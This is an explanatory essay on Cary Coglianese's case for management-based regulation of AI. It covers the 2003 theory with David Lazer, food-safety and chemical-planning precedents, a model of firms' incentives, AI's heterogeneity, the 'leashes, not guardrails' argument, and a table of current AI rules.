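# Cary Coglianese on Management-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence

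## What is management-based regulation, and when should it work?

Management-based regulation requires firms to plan for, monitor and reduce the risks they create, but lets them choose the specific measures. Government agencies have used it for decades to improve food safety and to reduce chemical accidents and pollution. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania and founding director of its Penn Program on Regulation, has argued since 2023 that governments should regulate AI mainly this way. He earlier spent a dozen years at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's profile, *Cary Coglianese*. There, he and his colleague David Lazer developed the theory on which his AI argument is based.

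Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, gave a single name to a practice that other scholars had called "enforced self-regulation" and "mandated self-regulation", among other names. Regulators of American mines, British railways and Australian workplaces had each developed some version of it, apparently without copying one another. Coglianese and Lazer mostly try to answer when it works better than the alternatives, which few people had asked.

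### Three stages, three kinds of rule

The theory divides a firm's activity into three stages: planning, action and output. Outputs include the goods the firm sells and side effects on other people, such as pollution, injuries or illness. All regulation ultimately aims at those side effects, but a rule can apply to any stage.

A regulator could use any of three kinds of rule to protect factory workers who breathe a hazardous vapour. A prescriptive rule, which the 2003 paper calls "technology-based", targets the acting stage by requiring the factory to install a certain kind of ventilation. A performance standard targets the output by requiring the factory to keep the vapour below a stated concentration, by whatever means it chooses. A management-based rule targets the planning stage. It requires the factory to find out where its workers are exposed, decide what to do about it, train its staff,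 check whether the measures work and revise them if they don't. The rule doesn't specify the equipment or a maximum concentration.

A prescriptive rule that requires every firm to use the same technology will demand too much of some firms and too little of others, and it gives them little reason to look for something cheaper or better. Performance standards avoid this, but they depend on the regulator being able to measure the output. So do most pollution taxes and tradeable permits, since the regulator must know how much each firm emits to calculate its tax or check that it holds enough permits.

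### How HACCP works

Food safety is the fullest example. US inspectors traditionally checked meat by looking at carcasses and smelling them, a method called "poke and sniff", but they couldn't see or smell bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system in which processors identify and control their own hazards. The rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), is short enough to follow step by step, using a hypothetical plant that makes cooked beef patties.

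The plant begins with a hazard analysis. It draws a flow chart of its process and lists the biological, chemical and physical hazards that are "reasonably likely to occur", including those that enter with the raw meat. Under the law, a hazard meets this standard if a prudent plant would control it because it has happened before or because there is a reasonable possibility that it will happen without controls.

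Next the plant identifies its critical control points, the steps at which a control can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. For patties, cooking is an obvious one. Each point needs a critical limit, the maximum or minimum value at which the step is still under control. Penn State's *Chapter 5*, a teaching text on HACCP for recipes, gives the example of pork chops cooked at 145°F for 15 seconds. That limit comes from the Food Code, a set of standards for food service. A meat plant under the USDA rule sets its own limits, but it must design them to meet any target or performance standard USDA has issued for the product.

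The plan must also state how and how often staff will monitor each control point. If the oven runs too cold, the plant must find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, prevent a recurrence, and keep any unsafe patties off the market. If a problem arises that the plan doesn't cover, the plant must hold the affected product while a trained person decides whether the plan needs to change. The plant must also reassess the plan at least once a year and whenever a change in ingredients, methods, staff or intended customers could affect the hazards.

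Employees record actual temperatures and times when they take them, with the date and a signature or initials, and the plant reviews those records before the product ships. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the USDA agency that enforces the rule, organizes the whole sequence into seven principles, from hazard analysis to recordkeeping, in its *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021). FSIS also publishes model plans for small plants, but it tells them that the models are not meant to be used as is and that each plant must fit the plan to its own products and processes.

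FSIS does not approve plans in advance. Its inspectors may read the plan and every record, watch the work, take their own measurements and collect samples. They may find the system inadequate if the plan falls short of the regulation or if employees are not performing the tasks in the plan, so the firm in effect writes a large part of the rule that inspectors enforce against it. A manager signs the plan, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the signature means that the plant "accepts and will implement" it.

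The USDA combined HACCP with performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Coglianese and Lazer explain that such standards would not be enough on their own because laboratories test only a limited number of samples, and fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back.

### A duty to plan and no duty to act

By contrast, Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 contains a planning mandate, a legal duty to analyse risks and write a plan for dealing with them. It has no implementation mandate, which would be a legal duty to carry out the plan.

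The Act covers facilities in listed industries that have at least ten full-time workers and handle a listed chemical above a threshold. According to MassDEP, the state's Department of Environmental Protection, the threshold for many chemicals is 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way. Every two years, a covered facility must trace how each chemical moves through production, work out what using it costs, list ways of using less, and judge which are technically and economically feasible. After one plan and two updates, it may switch to certain alternatives, such as an environmental management system.

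The state does put some pressure on facilities to plan carefully. Under MassDEP's regulations, a certified planner must attest, under penalty of law, that the plan shows "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate reductions, and a senior manager must vouch for its accuracy. The planner may be the facility's own employee. The plan stays on the premises, where state inspectors can read it, and the public sees only a summary.

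Whether to adopt any option is then "solely up to the facility", according to MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Plan and Plan Update Guidance* (2024). A facility that turns down a feasible option only has to explain why.

*TUR Planning and TUR Planners* (2021), a background paper by the state body that runs the TURA program, describes the planning duty as a compromise between industry and environmental and public-health advocates, adopted in place of bans or restrictions on particular chemicals. The drafters guessed that firms required to look for savings would find some and act on them voluntarily. Whether that is a good guess depends on the firm's incentives. The second half of the 2003 theory is an attempt to model those incentives.

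### Two conditions

In the first half, Coglianese and Lazer ask when a regulator should choose a management-based rule. They start by imagining that finding, writing and enforcing rules costs the government nothing. Any of the three kinds of rule would then work. A regulator could, for example, write an infinitely detailed prescriptive rule, adjusted for every plant and updated with every new machine. Real regulators have limited budgets, so the best rule is the one that reaches a given goal at the lowest combined cost to government and firms.

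The government's share of that cost depends on how expensive it is to measure outputs, or something that tracks them closely, and on heterogeneity, meaning how much firms differ from one another and how quickly their technology changes. Carbon dioxide emissions, for example, are cheap to measure because a regulator can calculate them from a plant's inputs, without a detector on the chimney. If most firms run similar operations with stable technology, the regulator can study the problem once and prescribe the answer. Combining the two factors gives four cases.

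| | Firms similar and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs cheap to measure** | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Outputs costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based regulation |

The bottom right-hand case is the hard one because the regulator can neither measure what it cares about nor prescribe a method that suits everyone. Food processing is an example. Laboratory results come late, and firms differ even within a narrow industry like fruit juice, where the US Food and Drug Administration observed that no two processors use the same source of ingredients or the same technique, or work in identical facilities. Preventing chemical accidents is another example. Serious accidents are rare, so a plant with a clean record may be safe or just lucky, and no laboratory test can show whether a firm handles its chemicals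 safely.

The theory behind management-based regulation assumes that a firm can generally work out how to reach the public goal more easily than the government can, because it knows its machines, its staff and how steps on the line tend to fail. The 2003 paper states this as an assumption made for the sake of analysis. Coglianese and Starobin (2020) also make this informational advantage central to their case in *Management-Based Regulation*, a later chapter on environmental law. If firms understand a hazard no better than the regulator does, there is much less to gain from letting them choose the measures.

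Coglianese and Lazer also assume that the government broadly knows what it wants, even if it has trouble measuring it. They don't ask whether the goal is worth its cost, so a management-based rule could succeed on their terms even if its costs exceed its benefits. They also don't treat the table's boundaries as strict. Compulsory good management might outperform the available technology even in a uniform industry, and a performance standard may suit one part of a problem but not the rest, which is roughly how pathogen limits came to be used alongside HACCP.

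### The firm's decision

Knowing more than the regulator doesn't give a firm a reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. The firm may prefer to keep quiet about a hazard and save the money it would spend on reducing it. The two-stage model is about how far penalties can change that preference.

At the first stage the firm decides whether to plan. Planning costs Cp. If the firm doesn't plan, it faces an expected penalty P1, which is the size of the sanction weighted by the chance of getting caught. At the second stage, with a plan in hand, the firm learns M, its own payoff from carrying the plan out. M counts the firm's private gains and costs only, so it can be negative even when the plan would do the public a great deal of good. If the firm shelves the plan, it faces an expected penalty P2. That leaves three possible results for the firm:

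- It doesn't plan: −P1.
- It plans and implements: M − Cp.
- It plans and shelves the plan: −Cp − P2.

The decision is easiest to solve by starting with the second stage. By then the firm has already spent Cp, so it implements whenever M is greater than −P2, or greater than zero if there is no penalty. At the first stage the firm doesn't yet know M, so it uses the expected value, E(M). It plans whenever E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1, or whenever E(M) is greater than Cp if there is no penalty.

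Setting both penalties to zero shows what the firm would do on its own, and therefore which mandate it needs. Each of the two quantities can be positive or negative, so there are four scenarios.

| Scenario | E(M) − Cp | M | Mandate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Positive | None |
| B | Negative | Positive | Planning only |
| C | Positive | Negative | Implementation |
| D | Negative | Negative | Both |

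In Scenario A, the firm correctly expects planning to be profitable. Voluntary schemes such as the European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme depend on this expectation, since waste often means inefficiency. In Scenario B, the firm wrongly expects planning to cost more than it will yield. A penalty larger than the gap between Cp and E(M) gets the firm to plan, and it then has its own financial reason to act on what it finds. The Massachusetts Act relies on firms being in Scenario B, and many do carry out their plans though they have no duty to do so.

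In Scenario C, the firm plans willingly, finds that carrying out the plan would lose it money, and stops, even where the public would gain more than the firm would lose. Regulators could punish firms that shelve their plans, but firms can anticipate the punishment, and the paper uses an example to show the consequences.

Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a process that saves it $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing useful or something that loses money. The firm can ignore a losing plan, so those outcomes count as zero and E(M) is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. The firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, which a regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. E(M) becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, or minus $100,000. No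 firm would then plan unless compelled, and the public would lose even the improvement that the firm might have made for its own profit.

If planning costs $60,000, the unregulated firm expects to gain $40,000 from it, so it plans. Under the implementation mandate, the firm expects planning to lose it $160,000, so it is better off planning only if P1 exceeds $160,000. The example also assumes that the regulator can force the firm to spend the $2 million, which in the model requires P2 to exceed $2 million. A firm facing an expected penalty of $500,000 for not implementing its plan would do better to shelve the plan and pay.

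An implementation mandate on its own therefore tends to undermine its own purpose, because it discourages planning and gives firms that do plan a reason to hide their findings. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such a mandate needs at least some planning requirements alongside it, if only to keep the firm's analysis open to inspection. Whistleblower protection, penalties for false data and independent measurements all help keep it open.

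Scenario D, in which the firm wants neither to plan nor to act, is in their view probably the most common. Their example is food safety, where investigators can seldom trace an illness back to one processing plant, so a careless plant escapes much of the consequences. HACCP therefore requires firms both to plan and to carry out their plans, and the regulator has to be good at checking both. Firms will write plans that are cheap to follow if the regulator can judge only whether they follow them, and will write good plans but skip the expensive parts if it can judge only the plans.

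The model describes a single firm, but a regulator writes one rule for many. In a varied industry, which is where the theory recommends this approach, some firms will be in Scenario A and others in Scenario D, and nobody learns M until the planning is over. The regulator therefore has to guess which scenario is typical. If it is D, requiring both planning and implementation is the safer choice, and the Massachusetts design needs good grounds for thinking that most firms are overlooking measures that would pay for themselves.

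### How much to specify, and who checks

After choosing its mandates, a regulator has to decide how detailed to make them. The Massachusetts statute asks for an evaluation of "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs" and says little more about what is appropriate. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is far more specific, listing eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, and requiring refresher training at least every three years. Vague criteria are hard to enforce fairly and give a firm room to win over its inspector, but very specific ones remove the flexibility that justified management-based regulation. Some agencies compromise by keeping the binding rule general and putting the detail in non-binding guidance, although firms may come to treat the guidance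 as binding.

Regulators must also decide whether to approve plans in advance. When the 2003 paper appeared, Canada required fish processors to get their HACCP plans approved before using them, and the United States did not. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference largely to money. Early review helps when it is hard to specify beforehand what a good plan looks like, or when firms are likely to treat planning as a formality. But it also takes up staff time that the agency needs for later inspections.

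Private auditors can do some of the checking, as the certified planners do in Massachusetts. They may know an industry better than a government inspector does. But the firm usually chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to oversee the auditors as well as the firm.

All of these arrangements require someone in government to recognise good management. Coglianese and Lazer concede that this may be hardest in the very industries where they recommend the approach, because whatever prevents a regulator from prescribing a method or measuring a result may also prevent it from telling a sound plan from a poor one.

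## Why does Coglianese think AI calls for this approach?

Coglianese's argument about AI starts from one of the two conditions in the 2003 theory, variation in what the regulator has to govern. In *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023), he thinks the variety among algorithms matters most for deciding how to regulate them, though he grants that people worry about algorithms that work autonomously and are hard to explain. He extended the argument to newer systems in two 2025 papers with Colton Crum, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Notre Dame.

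### What varies

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) distinguish four ways in which AI varies, which are design, training, use and problems. Design is how a model is built. Most current AI consists of neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass signals to one another, and engineers can arrange the layers in many ways. One arrangement, the convolutional network, long dominated image recognition. Engineers devised another, the transformer, for language and were surprised at how well it later worked on images.

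Two models with the same design can still behave differently because of how they were trained. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a model that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. It might learn to sort the scans by the timestamps in their corners and ignore the patient's chest. The same network trained on scans without timestamps would have to learn something else.

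The same AI model can be used for different purposes. Coglianese's 2023 article cites Meta's explanation that a model for recognising what is in a picture may help flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another.

The problems vary with both the use and the user. A tool that misreads cancer scans creates a different problem from one that brakes a car too late. If a language model invents a legal case, a skilled lawyer should notice, but a prisoner representing himself probably won't. Coglianese points out that nobody would need to regulate machine learning if people only did it as a mathematical hobby. Regulators ultimately care about the problems that come from its use, which the code alone doesn't reveal.

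Foundation models make all this worse because they are broadly trained and can be put to many uses, including some their developers did not foresee. A regulator can describe a good scalpel in some detail because it knows what a scalpel is for, and the same is often true of an AI tool that only classifies tumours. Coglianese and Crum compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife, which can hold more than 30 tools, but one that can also sharpen and reshape its own blades to suit the job. One study they cite found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models. They add that the argument also holds if AI is seen as an agent, since it would then resemble an expert who takes on very different jobs.

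The knife comparison supports their case for regulating users of AI better than their case for regulating developers. Most of the knife rules they list apply to people who carry or use knives: airline passengers, surgeons, hospital staff and children at summer camps. Management-based regulation of foundation models would also put duties on the developer. The better reason for those duties is that an AI developer, unlike a knife maker, can observe many of the uses of its product and change it afterwards.

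### One regulator or many

AI's heterogeneity also shapes Coglianese's view of who should regulate it. In early 2023 the US congressman Ted Lieu called for a dedicated AI agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one precedent, but it deals with one industry and one main kind of risk. Coglianese argues that an AI agency would need to understand financial markets to regulate trading algorithms, medicine to regulate diagnostic devices, and cars to regulate automated driving. No single body could have all that expertise, and existing agencies already have much of it.

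Coglianese points out that existing agencies had already acted on AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and had prodded Tesla into recalling more than 350,000 cars over its driver-assistance software. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised AI-based software for heart ultrasound. Coglianese accepts that these agencies need more data scientists, that a central expert body could advise them, and that no existing agency covers some problems. He gives social media as an example, which lawmakers could address by assigning it to an existing agency or creating a new one.

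This argument is convincing for AI inside a car or a medical device. It is less convincing for a foundation model, which may be built into both and into thousands of other products, and which neither agency would normally examine beforehand. By 2025 Coglianese and Crum were saying that no single regulatory body would be sufficient, which leaves room for a body that oversees general-purpose models alongside the specialist agencies.

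### Ruling out the alternatives

A prescriptive rule for AI would tell firms which algorithms to use, how to train them or what to use them for. Coglianese and Crum think regulators will rarely know enough to write one, since they would have to foresee uses that even the developers don't expect and keep up as the models change. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, may not prevent discrimination, because a model can pick up much the same information from postcodes. Coglianese and Crum warn that such blunt rules can also stop developers from finding and fixing bias.

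They still accept fixed rules where the risk is specific and the remedy is well understood. For example, a regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline information when someone asks how to harm themselves. The developer would still need a management system to look for risks that no rule covers.

To set a performance standard for AI, a regulator would need to state the required outcome precisely and be able to check it. Voluntary guidelines often call for algorithms that are "fair", "safe" or "explainable", but Coglianese asks how safe is safe enough. A standard can also miss problems that appear when the use changes. In one of Coglianese and Crum's examples, a restaurant uses a foundation model to take orders, which seems harmless, but later lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies, which a standard for accurate orders wouldn't cover.

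These standards still have a role when the task is narrow. An AI-assisted braking system should have to pass the same test as any other brakes. A foundation model inside a tool that only checks legal citations could be required to meet a standard for that task, even though the model can do many other things.

Disclosure rules require a firm either to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so that they can watch for errors and report them, or to publish its system's test results. Published results could help buyers compare products and give firms a reason to compete on safety. But someone must first decide what to test, and firms can tune their systems to score well without reducing the real problem. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model and its test results, but many are too technical for ordinary consumers. Coglianese and Crum would keep disclosure as a supplement,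 partly because a firm with a proper management system will already have produced information worth publishing.

Imposing liability after harm occurs doesn't require anyone to predict which fault will cause the damage. But it comes too late for the first victims, and uncertainty about what a court will decide weakens its deterrent effect on firms. A court may have to choose among the model's developer, the supplier of its training data, the company that adapted it and the person who used it. It may also be difficult to prove causation, or to show that harm was "foreseeable" when models solve tasks in ways that people don't expect. Very strict liability could also discourage useful applications. Coglianese and Crum still want to use liability alongside other tools, because no preventive rule will stop every harm.

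That leaves management-based regulation, which they call "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle the heterogeneity challenges" of these models. It doesn't require the regulator to know as much as the firm or to measure every outcome. But ruling out the alternatives doesn't fully make the case for management-based regulation, because it has some of the same faults. Just as firms can game a performance test, they can write plans that look thorough and are cheap to follow, as the 2003 model predicts.

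### Guardrails and leashes

Politicians often call for "guardrails" on AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum reject guardrails as the main model for regulating it. A guardrail is fixed, protects people only if someone knows where the road runs, and needs no attention once it is up. They apply the word to bans, required designs and set levels of performance. They argue that AI can be developed and used in too many ways for a regulator to set fixed limits for them all, and that rigid limits would also keep developers from finding useful new approaches.

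A leash gives a dog room to explore, but it protects the neighbours only while someone holds it. In their analogy, the firm is the dog walker, and the law requires it to keep watching its AI throughout development and use. A large dog in a playground needs a stronger leash than a small one in the wilderness, and they argue that a foundation model should likewise face broader duties than a model with one simple task. For this point they cite another of their papers, *On Leashing (and Unleashing) AI Innovation*, then forthcoming.

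Leashes and guardrails can be used together. A firm under a management-based rule would probably set fixed limits of its own, and the regulator could add targeted ones like the hotline response. The metaphor exaggerates the difference between the two approaches, since an agency that requires a certain ventilation system still has to inspect the factory and update the rule when better equipment appears. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that management-based regulation also needs continuing oversight, and warn that without it firms may produce the required analyses as a formality.

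### Are the harms hard to measure?

The 2003 theory recommends a performance standard when firms vary but outcomes are easy to measure, so variation alone doesn't justify management-based regulation. *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, is a shorter version of Coglianese's 2023 article. Its subtitle gives only AI's "extreme heterogeneity" as the reason management-based regulation is needed, but the essay adds that regulators will often be unable to specify outcomes in a form they can monitor.

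That premise holds better for foundation models than for single-purpose tools. Juice processors differ from one another, but they all pose much the same risk, that customers will fall ill. A single foundation model might contribute to bad legal advice, fraud and self-harm. Even if a regulator could measure each of these harms, it would need a separate measure for each, which makes the whole task harder. With single-purpose tools, a regulator can count crashes by self-driving cars, compare a scanner's missed tumours with a radiologist's, or check whether hiring software favours men.

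Recent evidence suggests that one kind of measurement is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported it in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task's difficulty by how long people take. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A computer can check many answers in coding and mathematics, but judging whether a model has picked a good research direction is slower and less certain. For one of the new tasks, METR's researchers had to score AI evaluations that models had designed, and they found none of the evaluations useful.

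These tests measure what a model can do, while a performance standard requires a measure of the harm it causes. A very capable model may do little damage if it has good safeguards, and the restaurant's ordering system can give the wrong answer about peanuts without being unusually capable. METR's finding makes it harder to use capability as a proxy for danger, for instance in a rule that requires extra precautions once a model reaches a certain test score, but it doesn't show that injuries or frauds are impossible to count.

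In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. If governments had one, performance standards would become practical for more uses of AI, and Coglianese's argument would apply to fewer. Tracking would help least with rare disasters, for the same reason that it helps little with chemical accidents.

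Other harms are hard to measure because nobody has defined them well. Coglianese and Crum say that management-based regulation is especially valuable for these harms, since it can force firms to define them more clearly and look for others. This goes beyond the 2003 theory, which assumed that the government broadly knew what it wanted. A firm that decides what counts as harm helps set the public goal and also chooses how to reach it, and it has an interest in defining harm narrowly.

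### Do firms know best when their models surprise them?

The 2003 theory also assumed that firms can generally find solutions more easily than the government can. Yet Coglianese and Crum say that AI developers are often surprised by what their models can do. They use this to argue against prescriptive rules, since a regulator could hardly forecast what the developer can't. But these surprises also undermine the theory's reason for relying on firms.

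Coglianese and Crum's argument can hold even if companies don't fully understand their models, because it requires only that they understand them better than regulators do. A company may have this advantage over an agency that has never seen the training data. Coglianese and Crum say that firms will "generally" be in a much better position than regulators to understand the uses and problems of their tools, provided they have the right incentives. They also note that users, not the companies, discovered some notable flaws in language models, which is why they want firms to set up channels for outside reports. On this view, the firm is the best place to collect knowledge about a model, including what outsiders discover.

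Events in 2026 tested the assumption. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments with unreleased models that led to cyberattacks on government websites and on firms such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MacCarthy and Beier call the harm foreseeable and blame inadequate procedures for development and testing. If they are right, the companies could have known enough but managed the risk badly, which is a failure that management-based regulation is meant to correct. If the companies couldn't have foreseen the attacks, a required risk plan might have missed them too. A fixed rule on isolating test systems from the internet might then have protected outsiders better, since it wouldn't depend on anyone predicting what a model would do.

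Some of the firms' advantage also comes simply from access to information that outsiders lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore knows much less than the company. Yet much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations reported significant uncertainty about it. A regulator with a legal right to see such material, and staff who can interpret it, could remove much of this difference in access. That would weaken the argument for leaving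 the choice of measures to firms, but it would also make their plans easier to audit.

### Frontier models as a narrower class

Coglianese's argument is strongest when "AI" includes everything from film recommendations to car brakes, but a government could regulate a smaller group of systems. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build expertise. They expect that the approach should become more rule-based over time.

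Schuett and colleagues share several of Coglianese's premises. They assume that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices, that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Coglianese and Crum see a drawback in binding principles: because nobody can measure compliance in advance, they think such principles work rather like liability after harm. The larger disagreement is about why detailed rules don't fit. Schuett and colleagues say an important reason is that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new, problems that time may resolve. Coglianese and Crum think the obstacle is the variety and constant change of the technology, which may well increase.

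Regulating only frontier models removes just some of that variety. These models come from a small number of companies and have more in common in design and training than AI as a whole, but their uses and the resulting problems are still as varied. Specific rules therefore look most feasible for precautions that don't depend on the final use. Schuett and colleagues examine nine safety practices, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. A rule could require every frontier developer to do both without anyone having to list how customers will use the model.

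Coglianese and Crum allow fixed standards where good practice has become clear, so they could accept such rules as additions to a leash. It is harder to settle how detailed the rules could be. *From Principles to Rules* includes among its examples a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities with a set protocol. METR has already had to add harder tasks to its own test suite, so a protocol written into law could soon be out of date. An agency might do better to require the testing and put the protocol in guidance that it can revise quickly.

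## What would firms and regulators have to do, and which AI rules already require it?

Testing would be one of several duties. In their 2025 papers, Coglianese and Crum describe a plan-do-check-act cycle in which a firm plans its measures, applies them, checks the results, corrects the faults and starts again. Together the two papers give enough detail to follow a firm through the cycle, though neither contains a draft statute.

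### From threshold to audit

Someone must first decide whether a use of AI is risky enough for the duties to apply. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether the law would regulate a person doing the same job. If so, the presumption is that the AI should be regulated too. If not, a regulator can still consider the worst that could happen because of the AI. A film recommender might lose its owner some subscribers, a chatbot might threaten customers, and a robotic pizza-delivery car might hit someone near a college campus.

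They would back up these rough questions with ordinary risk analysis and benefit-cost analysis. The analysis should cover how the developer obtained its training data and compare the tool's mistakes with those people already make. If nobody knows how the two compare, the rule could require the firm to find out before releasing the tool.

The worst-case question is useful for sorting single-purpose tools but hardly helps with foundation models, because a model with thousands of uses nearly always has a dangerous one. For foundation models, the important decision is how heavy the duties should be.

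Once a tool crosses the threshold, the firm documents its current uses, its goals and the ways it could fail or cause harm. The goals matter because training shapes a model to minimise its loss function, the formula used to measure its error. A social media company might train its recommender only to maximise watch time, or it might also include a penalty for exposing users to offensive content. A regulator who can see the firm's goals and loss function can tell whether the firm has bad aims, failed to build good aims into the training, or has a model whose behaviour matches neither its aims nor its training.

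The firm then chooses its controls. A rule might specify some kinds of practice, such as staff training or red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its faults), and leave the details to the firm. After release, the firm keeps monitoring the system, tells users about known problems and gives them a way to report new ones. Coglianese and Crum cite the Federal Aviation Administration's anonymous channel for reporting dangerous or impaired pilots, and AIAAIC, a private organisation that keeps a repository of AI incidents. A mandatory central repository would let firms and regulators check whether a fault in one product is related to known faults in others.

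The firm revises its plan as it learns more, and regulators, third parties or both audit the plan and how well the firm follows it. Auditors need access to records of the model's training and operation, so the rule has to specify which records the firm must keep. Coglianese and Crum would also allow emergency audits when a regulator learns of a dangerous defect in a particular model design or training method.

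The duties grow with the tool's capability, the danger of its setting and its past failures. If a training set or model design has leaked sensitive information before, for example, the regulator could require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or even its own approval of the firm's plan, which US meat plants don't need under HACCP. Coglianese and Crum give no scale for combining the three factors, so a regulator would have to decide whether a very capable model with a clean record needs closer watching than a weaker one with a bad record.

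### The Tempe crash

One night in March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to Coglianese and Crum, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, and whether her path would cross the car's. The human driver who was supposed to take over if the system failed was allegedly watching television on her phone.

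This use of AI would cross any sensible threshold, since the law already regulates human drivers. A careful plan would have listed at least two possible failures: the software might misjudge a person in the road, and the driver might stop paying attention. The firm would then have needed a control for each failure and tests showing that the controls worked.

Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or third-party auditor reviewing the company's plan would "perhaps" have recommended more night-time testing, which could have averted the crash. The facts of the crash give some reason to doubt this. The car detected the woman early enough to brake at city speeds, so darkness didn't hide her from its sensors. More night-time tests would have exposed the fault only if they included someone crossing in a way the software couldn't reliably interpret. A good reviewer might also have asked what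 the car should do while its software was uncertain, or how the company knew that its drivers were watching the road.

### Putting expert knowledge into training

A firm might consider human-guided training as one control, in which experts supply information that the training data lacks. Coglianese and Crum (2024), in *Taking Training Seriously*, argue that developers should use it more for high-stakes AI. Conventional training rewards a model for right answers however it reaches them, so a model could learn to classify chest X-rays by their timestamps. Adding a record of a radiologist's eye movements over the same scans would train the model to focus on the areas the radiologist examines.

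This knowledge can enter in three ways:

- **Through the data.** Developers alter the training examples. One team blurred the parts of each image that human annotators had not marked as important, to discourage the model from relying on them.
- **Through the architecture.** Engineers build a component into the network that imitates how people take in a whole image and its details, and guide it with maps of where people looked.
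- **Through the loss function.** Developers add a second penalty, so that the total loss is the classification error plus a measure of how far the model's attention departs from the experts'. A method called CYBORG compares the regions that drove the model's decision with the regions that people marked. A model that read the timestamp would score well on the first part and badly on the second.

Coglianese and Crum call changing the data the most straightforward approach. Adding a second penalty to the loss function works with many kinds of models and requires little extra computation. Changing the architecture requires redesigning part of the specific model being used.

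All three need experts' time, potentially for every training example, and nobody knows how many annotations are enough. If the expense leaves a developer with much less data, the model may perform worse. A radiologist's errors can also pass into the model, and it may be hard to tell whether a wrong diagnosis came from the radiologist or the machine. Once a model outperforms the experts, their guidance may hold it back. The maps of a model's attention are also questionable, since simple changes to the input data can distort them.

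Most of the paper's examples involve images, though Coglianese and Crum expect other kinds of AI to benefit too. The method seems harder to apply to a foundation model as a whole, because a developer that can't list the model's uses can't easily decide which experts to ask.

By 2025 Coglianese and Crum were saying that a management-based rule would make firms consider human-guided training and explain whether and how they would use it, but wouldn't make them adopt it. That fits their theory, since requiring a training method would be prescriptive, and a hospital supplier might sensibly decide that cropping out the timestamps is cheaper. The 2024 paper also suggests that regulators could offer faster approval or exemptions to developers who document human guidance. If those rewards were large, firms would have little choice but to use it.

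### Rules that already follow the pattern

Coglianese and Crum saw the United States, the European Union and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) converging on the same structure, a risk threshold followed by management duties. They classify the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and ISO's AI standards as management-based, and say the Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows the plan-do-check-act cycle. Two later American measures that they don't discuss, a 2025 White House memorandum and California's SB 53, also fit the definition of management-based regulation.

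| Instrument | Who is bound | Process required | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | Nobody, unless a contract or another law provides for it | Voluntary since 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Run and keep improving an AI management system | Private certifiers, if the organisation wants a certificate | Voluntary since 2023 |
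| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | Manage risk throughout the system's life | Often the provider before sale, national authorities afterwards | Applies from December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Seven practices for high-impact AI | The agency, which reports to the White House budget office | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | State officials | In effect since January 2026 |

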